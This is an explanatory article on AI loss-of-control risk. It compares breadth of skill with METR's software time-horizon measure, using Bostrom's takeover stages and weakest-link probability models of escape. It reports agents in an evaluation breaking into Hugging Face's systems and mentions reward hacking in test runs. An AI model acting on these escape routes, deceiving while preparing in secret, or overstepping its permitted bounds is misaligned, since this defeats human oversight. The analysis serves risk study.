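# Breadth of competence versus long task horizons as a measure of loss-of-control risk

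## Loss of control, breadth and time horizon: what the terms mean

In the AI safety literature, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The systems at issue are mostly agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. To judge how near loss of control might be, researchers measure what agents can do without help. The best-known measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which estimates the length of software task an agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set itself the goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term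 risk of loss of control.

People who study loss-of-control risk disagree about whether the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete is a good guide to it, or whether the range of things the system can do matters more.

### Loss of control, containment failure and misuse

A containment failure occurs when an AI system acts outside its permitted bounds but people can still stop it and repair the damage. In a large containment failure in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company traced the attack to its own agents and moved to contain them. The incident was serious enough to change OpenAI's priorities, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that growth in its safety and alignment research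 picked up afterward. But it was not a loss of control, because people could still halt the agents.

Misuse also differs from loss of control, because a person directs the system to do harm. A fraudster who has a model write ten thousand deceptive emails remains in control of it. Misuse can become loss of control, however. If a thief copies a model and sets it to earn money online, that is misuse. It becomes loss of control if the system stops following the thief's orders and nobody else can shut it down either.

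The distinction between a containment failure and a loss of control depends heavily on how "readily" is interpreted. An escape that engineers end in an afternoon is plainly a containment failure, but one that takes a year to end and requires replacing half a country's servers is harder to classify. The distinction still matters for measurement. A system needs only one skill to get past a single barrier once, but to stay out of control it has to keep defeating people who are trying to regain control and can change their methods, for example by revoking passwords, freezing bank accounts or cutting the power. The argument over breadth is largely about how many kinds of skill that would take.

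### Domain, breadth and narrow long-horizon skill

A domain is a family of tasks that draw on the same skills. Warehouse work is one domain, because picking, packing and stacking all require handling objects in a cluttered space. Breadth is the range of domains in which a system is competent enough to act without help. A system that could keep a company's accounts, negotiate with its suppliers and defend its servers on its own would have breadth across three domains.

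Narrow long-horizon skill is the ability to complete long tasks in one domain without matching ability in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, comes close to a pure case. METR put its horizon on software tasks at about two hours. In a later note for METR, one of the method's main authors put the model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Breadth can be defined in terms of time horizon. In principle, one could measure an AI system's horizon in every domain, and its breadth would be the number of domains in which that horizon is long enough for the purpose at hand. The dispute is over whether loss-of-control risk is more closely associated with the system's longest horizon in any domain or with its breadth.

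### How METR measures a time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure because scores on AI tests had no clear meaning outside the tests. According to METR's announcement of the paper (2025), they chose time because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps, and because the time human experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

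METR starts from a fixed suite of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the result.

METR then times people doing the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one contractor needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. When METR has no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks, most often for the longest tasks. The January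 suite had 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of them.

METR next turns the model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, a program that supplies tools and manages the model's interaction with the task. It tunes this setup on a small separate set of tasks, then does six independent runs of each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and correct the scores.

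The last step is a curve. METR fits a logistic function that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p is the predicted probability that the agent completes it, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Every doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β).

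For example, an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6 has about a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task, because four hours is two doublings longer than an hour and p = 1/(1 + e^1.2). At the 80% horizon, p = 0.8 and the odds of success are four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below an hour, or about 12 minutes. The same agent's horizon is therefore one hour or 12 minutes, depending on the reliability required.

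Two parameters determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. According to the note for METR, an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks. If the agent above improved on long tasks, so that h rose to 70 minutes and β fell to 0.5, its 80% horizon would fall from twelve minutes to about ten, even though it had become no worse at any task.

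The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption by refitting data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere the curve was close to the straight line the formula assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed most of the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the steep rise in time horizons in those years probably required little added ability.

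Other changes to the analysis affect the trend less than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

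### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only from what came before. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

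METR also warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a job. The hours are how long the tasks would take a newcomer without context, such as a freelancer in the first days of a contract, and someone who knows the project would often be quicker. Most jobs involve other people and work that isn't scored automatically. The horizon doesn't directly measure ability in other domains, where METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude.

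Reliability is another limit. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart has no data at 95% or 99%. He is right that these data are missing, and METR cannot easily supply them. According to an estimate in its author's note, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, almost none of them faulty.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic, citing a list that METR's own researchers drew up. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few make a resource scarce, and very few penalize mistakes heavily. Witkin concludes that we learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. That goes too far, since writing a program that takes an expert a day is real work even in a tidy setting. But the omissions matter for loss of control, because a system that people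 are trying to shut down has opponents and limited money and computing power, and it may not get a second attempt.

### The software series up to November 2026

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January 2026 release, METR re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite and found faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table gives selected values from that release and a later value for Claude Opus 4.6 reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

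| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
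| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do, and the method needs many failures to locate the point where success turns into failure. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at around sixteen hours, and warned that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

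METR published its answer to that problem on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. It reports that models did worse where the work called for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the headline figures third-hand, citing The Information. Faisal writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

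A doubling time of 3.6 months means about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold for a doubling time of seven months. The 3.6-month figure does not by itself show a new acceleration, because METR's January figure for models since 2024 was already shorter, at just under three months. It looks like an acceleration when compared with the four-month doubling time that both secondary reports attribute to the original chart, but METR's original figure was seven months.

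Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks set by its own staff rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. That would put the 50% horizon on such work at a few hours at most, compared with about a week on the benchmark. Some of the gap may come from how people count human time, since METR bases its figures on a generally skilled programmer and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that the gap is too wide for this to explain. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, he puts the horizon on real work at 80% success at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. The exact multiples deserve little trust because they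 depend on the extrapolation and the adjustment, but a week-long horizon on METR's tasks clearly does not mean that an agent can work dependably for a week in an office.

### The question and four answers to it

The dispute is whether the risk of losing control of AI depends more on competence across many domains or on the ability to complete ever longer tasks in one. Some hold that breadth matters more, because a system resisting people would need money, cooperation and physical supplies as well as code, and could fail for lack of any of them. Others hold that task length matters more, because taking and keeping control is a long project, and agents have most lacked the ability to carry long projects through. Others think skill in AI research alone is enough, since a system that can build better AI can acquire any other skills it lacks. Still others think hacking alone is enough, since a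 system that can break into the computers that institutions run on could copy itself beyond reach and take what it needs from there.

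## The case that breadth is what matters

Some machines are far better than any person at one thing and threaten nobody. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives the examples of chess programs and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He calls such systems narrow AI, meaning AI trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A top chess program may find moves that no human could have predicted, but it generally can't do anything except play chess. Even an engine that beat today's best engine every time could not rent a server or talk a guard into opening a door.

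Skill at software plausibly gives an agent much more power than skill at chess, so an agent that could work on software for a month unaided is less obviously harmless than a chess engine. People who think breadth matters most therefore add that taking power, and especially keeping it, requires many different skills at once, because opponents will look for any skill the agent lacks.

A case of this kind came up in the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on an AI's possible powers in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One reader feared an AI that only traded shares and ended up with trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets and make anyone who wanted shares sign for them on paper, in person. The AI would be unable to respond, because its only skill depends on a market that people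 can close. Another comment pointed out that it could still do enormous damage before then. But if people can stop the damage by closing a market, and then repair it, the failure is one of containment rather than a loss of control.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the same pattern, though it is weak evidence unless the agents were also trying hard to avoid being halted.

### What a system would need

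Bostrom's chapter has the best-known list of the skills involved, which he calls superpowers. The guide summarises what an AI would use each one for.

| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
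| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI has a superpower in an area only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation in that area. The guide outlines a takeover in four stages: researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, it prepares in secret while appearing friendly, and it acts openly. Skill at AI research might be enough for the first two stages, but the third depends on planning and deceiving people, and the fourth depends on defeating them.

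Some of Bostrom's views fit poorly with the breadth argument, however. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), notes that he denies an AI would need "general" intelligence and is agnostic about which structure of abilities could match or outclass human performance. He also thinks one narrow skill can produce others, so that an AI very good at AI research might build itself social skills. He argues that a system strong in only a few narrow areas could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But that last claim is about a system that is patient, internally coordinated and without opponents, so it is compatible with the breadth argument, which is about systems that do have opponents.

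Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets three conditions for the systems that worry him. A system must have advanced capability, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. It must be able to plan, which means it makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. It must also have strategic awareness, meaning its model is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. As a rough test of this awareness, the system should be able to predict what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a person could.

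These conditions explain more precisely than the word "narrow" why game-playing programs are harmless. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. An agent that writes software for a month has probably read a great deal about companies, governments and off switches, so this particular protection does not apply to it.

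Carlsmith requires competence only at "some set of tasks", and he says explicitly that the system need not be an AGI. He deliberately set a low threshold to include systems that might not be very threatening on their own, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. His conditions are therefore more useful for identifying systems that are not dangerous than for identifying those that are.

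Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In early 2025 he thought only humans had all three. AI systems could be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous within a limited scope. He proposes strict liability for harm for developers of systems that combine all three properties, and safe harbours for developers of more limited ones. He counts long-range planning as part of autonomy, so a long time horizon would count towards the danger but would not be enough without high generality and intelligence.

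In the bullseye argument, all possible AI systems form a large target, and those able to take over the world are a small bullseye in the middle. Billions of humans have general intelligence, but none of them could take over the world. To do so, an agent would have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running large organisations, and the best in each field is usually a specialist. It would have to be that good relative to all the other agents around at the time, including other AIs, so general progress in AI does not by itself bring any one system closer to being able to take over.

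The strength of this argument depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose that one person in a thousand reaches the necessary level in each of five fields. If the fields are independent, one person in 10^15 reaches it in all five, so a world of eight billion people almost certainly contains nobody who does. If the same people are at the top of every field, there are eight million of them. Humans fall somewhere between these extremes, and there is no strong reason to expect AI systems to fall in the same place. Companies also train AI systems for the work they want done rather than picking them at random, and running a multinational company draws on most of the skills in the bullseye.

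### Weakest links, O-rings and founders

The simplest way to formalise the argument is a weakest-link model, in which success needs every required skill and the worst one limits the whole. If q₁ to qₙ are a system's chances of succeeding at each of n necessary things, its overall chance is

P = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

This rule suits a contest, because if people trying to regain control can choose where to challenge the system, they will choose the area where it is weakest, and its strengths elsewhere will not help it.

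A harsher rule comes from economics. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed what he called the O-ring production function, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A product needs n tasks, and q for each task is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, given the skill of the worker who does it. Expected output is then

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

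where k is capital, α is how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. The important part is the product in the middle. One worker with a q near zero ruins the work of everybody else, and employing more people of middling skill cannot make up for it. Leaving out the economic terms and reading each q as a probability gives P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Under this rule, improving one skill raises P more when the other skills are already high. Raising q₅ by one percentage point adds about 0.0096 to P if the other four are at 0.99, and 0.0024 if they are at 0.7. So a system that is excellent at nearly everything looks safe to anyone monitoring it while one skill is missing, then becomes dangerous very quickly when it acquires that skill.

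Aguirre applies the same arithmetic to the steps of a single task, whereas Kremer applies it to different kinds of work. Aguirre points out that a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time if each step is done correctly 97% of the time. Multiplication alone therefore cannot decide between breadth and length, because a long task in a single domain also requires many things to all go right. The breadth argument has to add that these things are of different kinds, so that excellence at one does not help with another.

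The economist Edward Lazear's model of entrepreneurship, from the mid-2000s, helps to explain when that is true. People in his model have two skills, x₁ and x₂. An employee can specialise in the better one and earn max(x₁, x₂). A founder needs both and earns λ × min(x₁, x₂), where λ is the market value of running a business. Someone with skills of 0.7 and 0.7 earns more as a founder whenever λ exceeds 1, while someone with 0.99 and 0.05 does so only if λ exceeds 19.8. Consistent with the model, Lazear found that Stanford business graduates with more varied backgrounds were more likely to become founders.

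An AI system working inside a company is like an employee. It can be useful with a single skill because colleagues supply the other skills and resources it needs, including electricity. A system acting outside anyone's control is closer to a founder, since nobody is assigned to cover its gaps. Lazear argued that even founders who hire people must know enough about a field to judge whom to hire in it.

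### An example with five skills

Suppose that staying out of human control requires five skills, such as hacking, handling money, persuasion, planning and keeping hardware running. A generalist system has a 0.7 chance of succeeding at each. A specialist has a 0.99 chance at four of them and a 0.05 chance at the fifth. These numbers are invented to show how the two systems compare under different assumptions.

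| Rule | Generalist | Specialist | Specialist that buys in the fifth skill at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (O-ring) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Lowest (weakest link) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Highest (any one skill is enough) | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Under the product rule, the generalist is more than three times as likely to succeed as the specialist, even though it is worse at four of the five skills. Perfecting the specialist's four strong skills would raise its chance of success only from 0.048 to 0.05. If these numbers are roughly right, a further tenfold increase in the specialist's software horizon would make it hardly more dangerous, so that horizon would be a poor measure of the risk.

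The specialist in this example is also quite broad. A narrower system, with one skill at 0.99 and the other four at 0.05, would have a chance of about six in a million.

The third column shows that this result is fragile. If the specialist can pay or persuade somebody to supply the missing skill at 0.7, its chance rises to 0.67, four times the generalist's. Even help that worked 18% of the time would let the specialist overtake the generalist. So the breadth argument depends heavily on whether a system can substitute for the skills it lacks. The later discussions of physical capability and of how small groups have seized power cover the evidence on recruiting people for this.

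Hiring help carries risks that the table leaves out. Someone hired to keep stolen servers running may talk to the police. If each helper has an even chance of exposing the scheme, the specialist's chance of success falls from 0.67 to 0.34. A system that had to hire for three of the five skills would have a chance of only 0.04. Hiring can therefore make up for one gap more easily than for many, so some of the breadth argument holds even if hiring is possible.

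The product rule also assumes that the five outcomes are independent. They may not be. If people are inattentive for a month, everything gets easier for the system at once. Without assuming independence, probability theory gives only limits:

max(0, q₁ + … + qₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(q₁, …, qₙ)

For the generalist these limits are 0 and 0.7, so the correlation between outcomes matters a great deal. For the specialist they are 0.01 and 0.05, because a system with one very weak skill that it cannot replace is unlikely to succeed however correlated its outcomes are.

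Repeated attempts also help the specialist less than one might expect. Twenty independent attempts would give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But a system that fails because it can't persuade people will probably fail for the same reason next time, and the people it failed against will have tightened their defences.

The example also shows a difficulty in measuring breadth. A framework by Morris and colleagues, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), separates performance, or depth, from generality, which is the range of tasks where a system reaches a target level of performance. At a target of 0.5, the generalist is competent in five domains and the specialist in four, but at 0.9 the generalist is competent in none and the specialist still in four. A count of domains means little without a stated target, and in a contest the right target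 depends on how good the opponents are.

### If skills improve together

A critic can accept this arithmetic and say that the specialist doesn't exist. Chess engines are narrow because their makers trained them on chess, but language models learn to predict text of every kind. Aguirre argues that calling them narrow is misleading, because predicting text well requires many different abilities. He says that the abilities in which AI still trailed human experts when he wrote are "not independent" and that an increase in one typically comes with increases in others. If so, a model that can do a month of software work will also be good at persuasion and planning, and the length of its software tasks will be a reasonable guide to its breadth.

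Skills can rise together and still be far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for software is about 60 times its horizon for making coffee, a gap of nearly six doublings. If both horizons doubled every four months, coffee would trail software by about two years. If they doubled every seven months, it would trail by nearly three and a half. Making coffee is only one task and has little strategic importance. But if a skill necessary for loss of control trails by that much, a software horizon will signal danger years early. The gaps may also be closing or widening, which can be checked against the data on whether AI skills rise together.

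In a stronger version of the objection, Carlsmith complains that the contrast between AGI and narrow AI conflates a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. A system that lacks a skill today but could learn it in a week is narrow only in what it can do now. Defenders of the breadth argument can answer this by counting what a system could learn before people stop it, but measuring its present abilities will then not be enough.

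### If many narrow systems work together

Breadth might also come from a collection of systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a large and growing set of systems that each perform some task for a client. Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) summarize the idea as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". One of the services would be developing new services, so the set could expand to cover almost anything without any single system being general.

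Drexler suggests representing tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service would cover a region of this space, with broader services covering larger regions, and a request would go to the service whose region is nearest. Gaps between regions would represent services that nobody has developed yet. Some of this already existed on a small scale. He cites a translation system with thousands of small networks. A managing component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and the networks came to specialise without anyone assigning them a subject. He compares this with human organisations, which routinely do things that no member could do alone.

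If narrow systems can be combined to produce broad competence, the narrowness of any one system is little reassurance. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, since many smaller systems that interact can together have what he calls advanced capability.

Defenders of the breadth argument can accept the point, because breadth is still just as important, but it is now needed in whatever coordinates the services. A chess engine does not become more dangerous because it shares a server with a thousand other programs. The danger depends on whether something can direct them all to one end, which is a separate skill. Drexler says that managing across tasks takes skills that overlap only a little with the knowledge needed for the tasks themselves. In the earlier example, five services with a 0.99 chance of success each have a joint chance of 0.48 if their coordinator succeeds half the time.

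A takeover that relied on other AI services would also require those services to be available. Drexler thinks that collusion among AI systems with different roles is fragile and easy to disrupt, and that a well-prepared world with strong AI-based security need not be vulnerable to takeover even by superintelligent agents. But he warned that the same services could make it easier to build dangerous agents. He also expected generality to remain difficult for single systems, whereas since 2019 general-purpose language models have combined translation, programming, tutoring and many other abilities in one network. Evaluators should test an agent with the other systems it could call on, because testing a model by itself can understate its breadth.

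### If strategic skill matters more than the number of domains

The post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues for watching for "strategically superhuman" agents instead of counting the domains in which an AI is competent. Such agents are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Among people, outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen have the relevant skills. An AI with those skills would not need to be good at handling a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay or persuade a human to solve one. The post predicts that existential risk from AI agents will arrive no sooner than agents with human-level strategic skill, and probably soon after. It describes efforts to build AI chief executives and presidents as the most worrying, since those jobs demand this skill most directly.

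In the five-skill example, strategic skill accounts for the change from the second column to the third, because it raises every other skill that can be obtained with money or persuasion. It therefore matters more than an ordinary domain, and a measure of breadth that gave persuasion and warehouse work equal weight would be a poor guide to risk.

But strategic skill is itself broad. The post says it is no more a single capability than intelligence is, and divides it into predicting how people and groups will behave; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and building coalitions; and planning and acquiring resources over years. An agent that could plan over years but couldn't persuade anyone would not qualify. The argument is better read as a shorter, better-chosen list of necessary skills than as a rejection of breadth, though planning over years also brings in the long horizons that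 the breadth argument was meant to play down. The post concedes that its threshold is about as vague as the alternatives, and nobody can yet test for strategic skill the way METR tests for software skill.

The post also says that keeping an AI under control requires identifying every set of capabilities that would be sufficient for escape. There may be several such sets, and a system needs only one of them. Its overall chance is then at least as good as its chance on its best route:

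P ≥ max over routes (product of the q's that the route needs)

The generalist has a 0.17 chance of completing a route that needs five skills. If another route needs only two of them, its chance rises to 0.49, and the other three skills are no longer a barrier. Anyone making the breadth argument therefore has to show that every workable route needs many skills, which is much harder than showing that one does. People who think skill in AI research or hacking is enough on its own are, in effect, claiming that some route needs only one skill.

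## The case that task length is what matters

People who think task length matters most start from the example of the 2023 chatbot. It could discuss contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, and its knowledge was broader than almost anyone's, but it posed little risk of taking control because it answered each question and stopped. On this view, a system could have every skill on Bostrom's list and still pose little threat if it lost track of its task after twenty minutes, because taking and keeping control would be a long project.

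### Staying on course

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes how agents typically fail at tasks that take hours. They lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from the goal. These are all losses of coherence, meaning that the agent's actions no longer fit a single evolving picture of its goal and plan. None is specific to software. An agent that forgets which supplier it has paid fails in the same way as one that forgets which file it has edited, so an agent that learned to stay on course in programming might well stay on course in purchasing.

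In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives reasons to expect coherence to be hard in every domain. He points out that the longer a language model works on something, the further its situation gets from anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and real time, so developers can gather fewer examples. These obstacles affect bookkeeping as much as programming, and a method that overcomes them in one should help in the other.

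Some evidence suggests that different long tasks draw on the same skills. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a workshop paper, hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and describes simple tests of each. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. But newer models tend to be better at most things, which would produce high correlations anyway. SWE-bench also covers only software, so the result doesn't show that coherence carries over to persuasion or running a warehouse.

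How far coherence on long tasks carries over between domains may depend on how models acquire it. One reader of Ngo's post expected that models trained mostly on short tasks would need only a little tuning on longer ones. In that case, coherence comes with general ability and should appear in many domains at about the same time. The same reader reported that several other researchers thought models would need a great deal of training on long tasks. If so, coherence will appear first where such training is practical, mainly in work that a program can check.

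Some of the ability to complete long tasks comes from the scaffold around the model, which Chen and colleagues report often limits task length more than the model does. This supports the case for transfer, since a scaffold that keeps good notes is useful in many kinds of work. It also makes a measured horizon less reassuring, because someone who copied the model could give it a better scaffold.

### How length brings breadth with it

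Ngo proposes measuring progress towards AGI by comparing AI systems with people who have limited time. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. The AI has no time limit.

| t | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects, answering trivia |
| 1 minute | Looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
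| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The examples get broader further down the table. An exam tests one subject, but founding a company involves hiring, selling, bookkeeping and making a product. A founder who can't do one of these has to notice and find someone who can. So a system that could complete most month-long projects would need much of the breadth that the rival position requires.

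This argument works only if long tasks require a mix of skills. METR's rule against counting a thousand separate problems as one long task ensures that a long task is a single piece of work, but not that it is varied. METR's own example, debugging a complex system, is entirely software work, and an agent could do it for a month without negotiating with anybody.

Ngo's definition avoids this problem because it already includes breadth, in the words "most cognitive tasks". Suppose cognitive work consisted of five equally important domains, and a system could match experts for a week in one, a day in another, and an hour, ten minutes and two minutes in the rest. It would be roughly a one-hour AGI, because an hour is the median. Extending its best domain from a week to a year would change nothing. The t-AGI framework therefore supports length as a measure only when length is measured across most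 domains, and it gives little support to using a software horizon alone. It is also less strict than the weakest-link model, because a median ignores how bad the worst domains are.

The framework did reasonably well as a forecast. In early 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. METR's measured time horizon on software tasks reached an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, about when Ngo expected, though his forecast covered most cognitive tasks rather than just software. Ngo also expected that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at typical manual labour and at robustly pursuing a plan over several days.

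He extends the definition to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t, and he thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Group size matters a great deal for loss of control because many people would be trying to regain control. METR compares an agent with only one person, and an agent that could do a month of one engineer's work might still lose to a hundred engineers working for a day.

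### Long tasks and wanting

The arguments so far concern what a system can do, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2023), connects task length with what a system will try to do in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. This definition makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

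Soares considers the link to long tasks almost tautological. A long project in the real world runs into surprises, so finishing it takes skill at working out what has gone wrong, getting round it and returning to the original direction, which is the behaviour his definition describes. If he is right, task length is tied to loss-of-control risk in a way that breadth is not. A system that can finish a year-long project must be good at pushing past obstacles, and an attempt to switch it off is one such obstacle. A broad system that only answers questions has no tendency to push past people who get in its way.

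Critics replied that the definition is too weak to establish danger. A language model could suggest a way around each obstacle whenever someone asked, and software could carry out the suggestions. Together they would complete long tasks and so "want" things by that definition, but they would want whatever their user had asked for, and would stop when the user stopped asking. One of Soares's defenders accepted that such a system would be very safe, but said it would still count as wanting things. The post is about whether long-horizon ability comes with wanting, which is a separate question from whether people can see and control what a system wants.

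That defence is fair, but it leaves the case for task length much weaker. Length would measure the risk only if long-horizon ability brought goals that people can't redirect, and nothing in the definition implies that. Another critic doubted the link for design work, where a system might produce an excellent plan for a rocket without having to recover from a surprise. The definition also includes some breadth, since it requires success against a wide variety of obstacles. An agent that gets past every software bug but gives up when a bank asks for a phone call wants its outcome only in a limited sense.

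### Whether long-term planning gives AI an advantage

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI will have the least advantage over people in long-term planning. Even if someone built a powerful AI with long-term goals, they argue, its opponents would be people with their own AI tools, including tools that pursue only short-term goals. A short-term goal in their sense has a result that people can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A strategy for a company's next decade doesn't qualify, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. They say that losing control requires AIs with long-term goals to dominate all others in several key domains.

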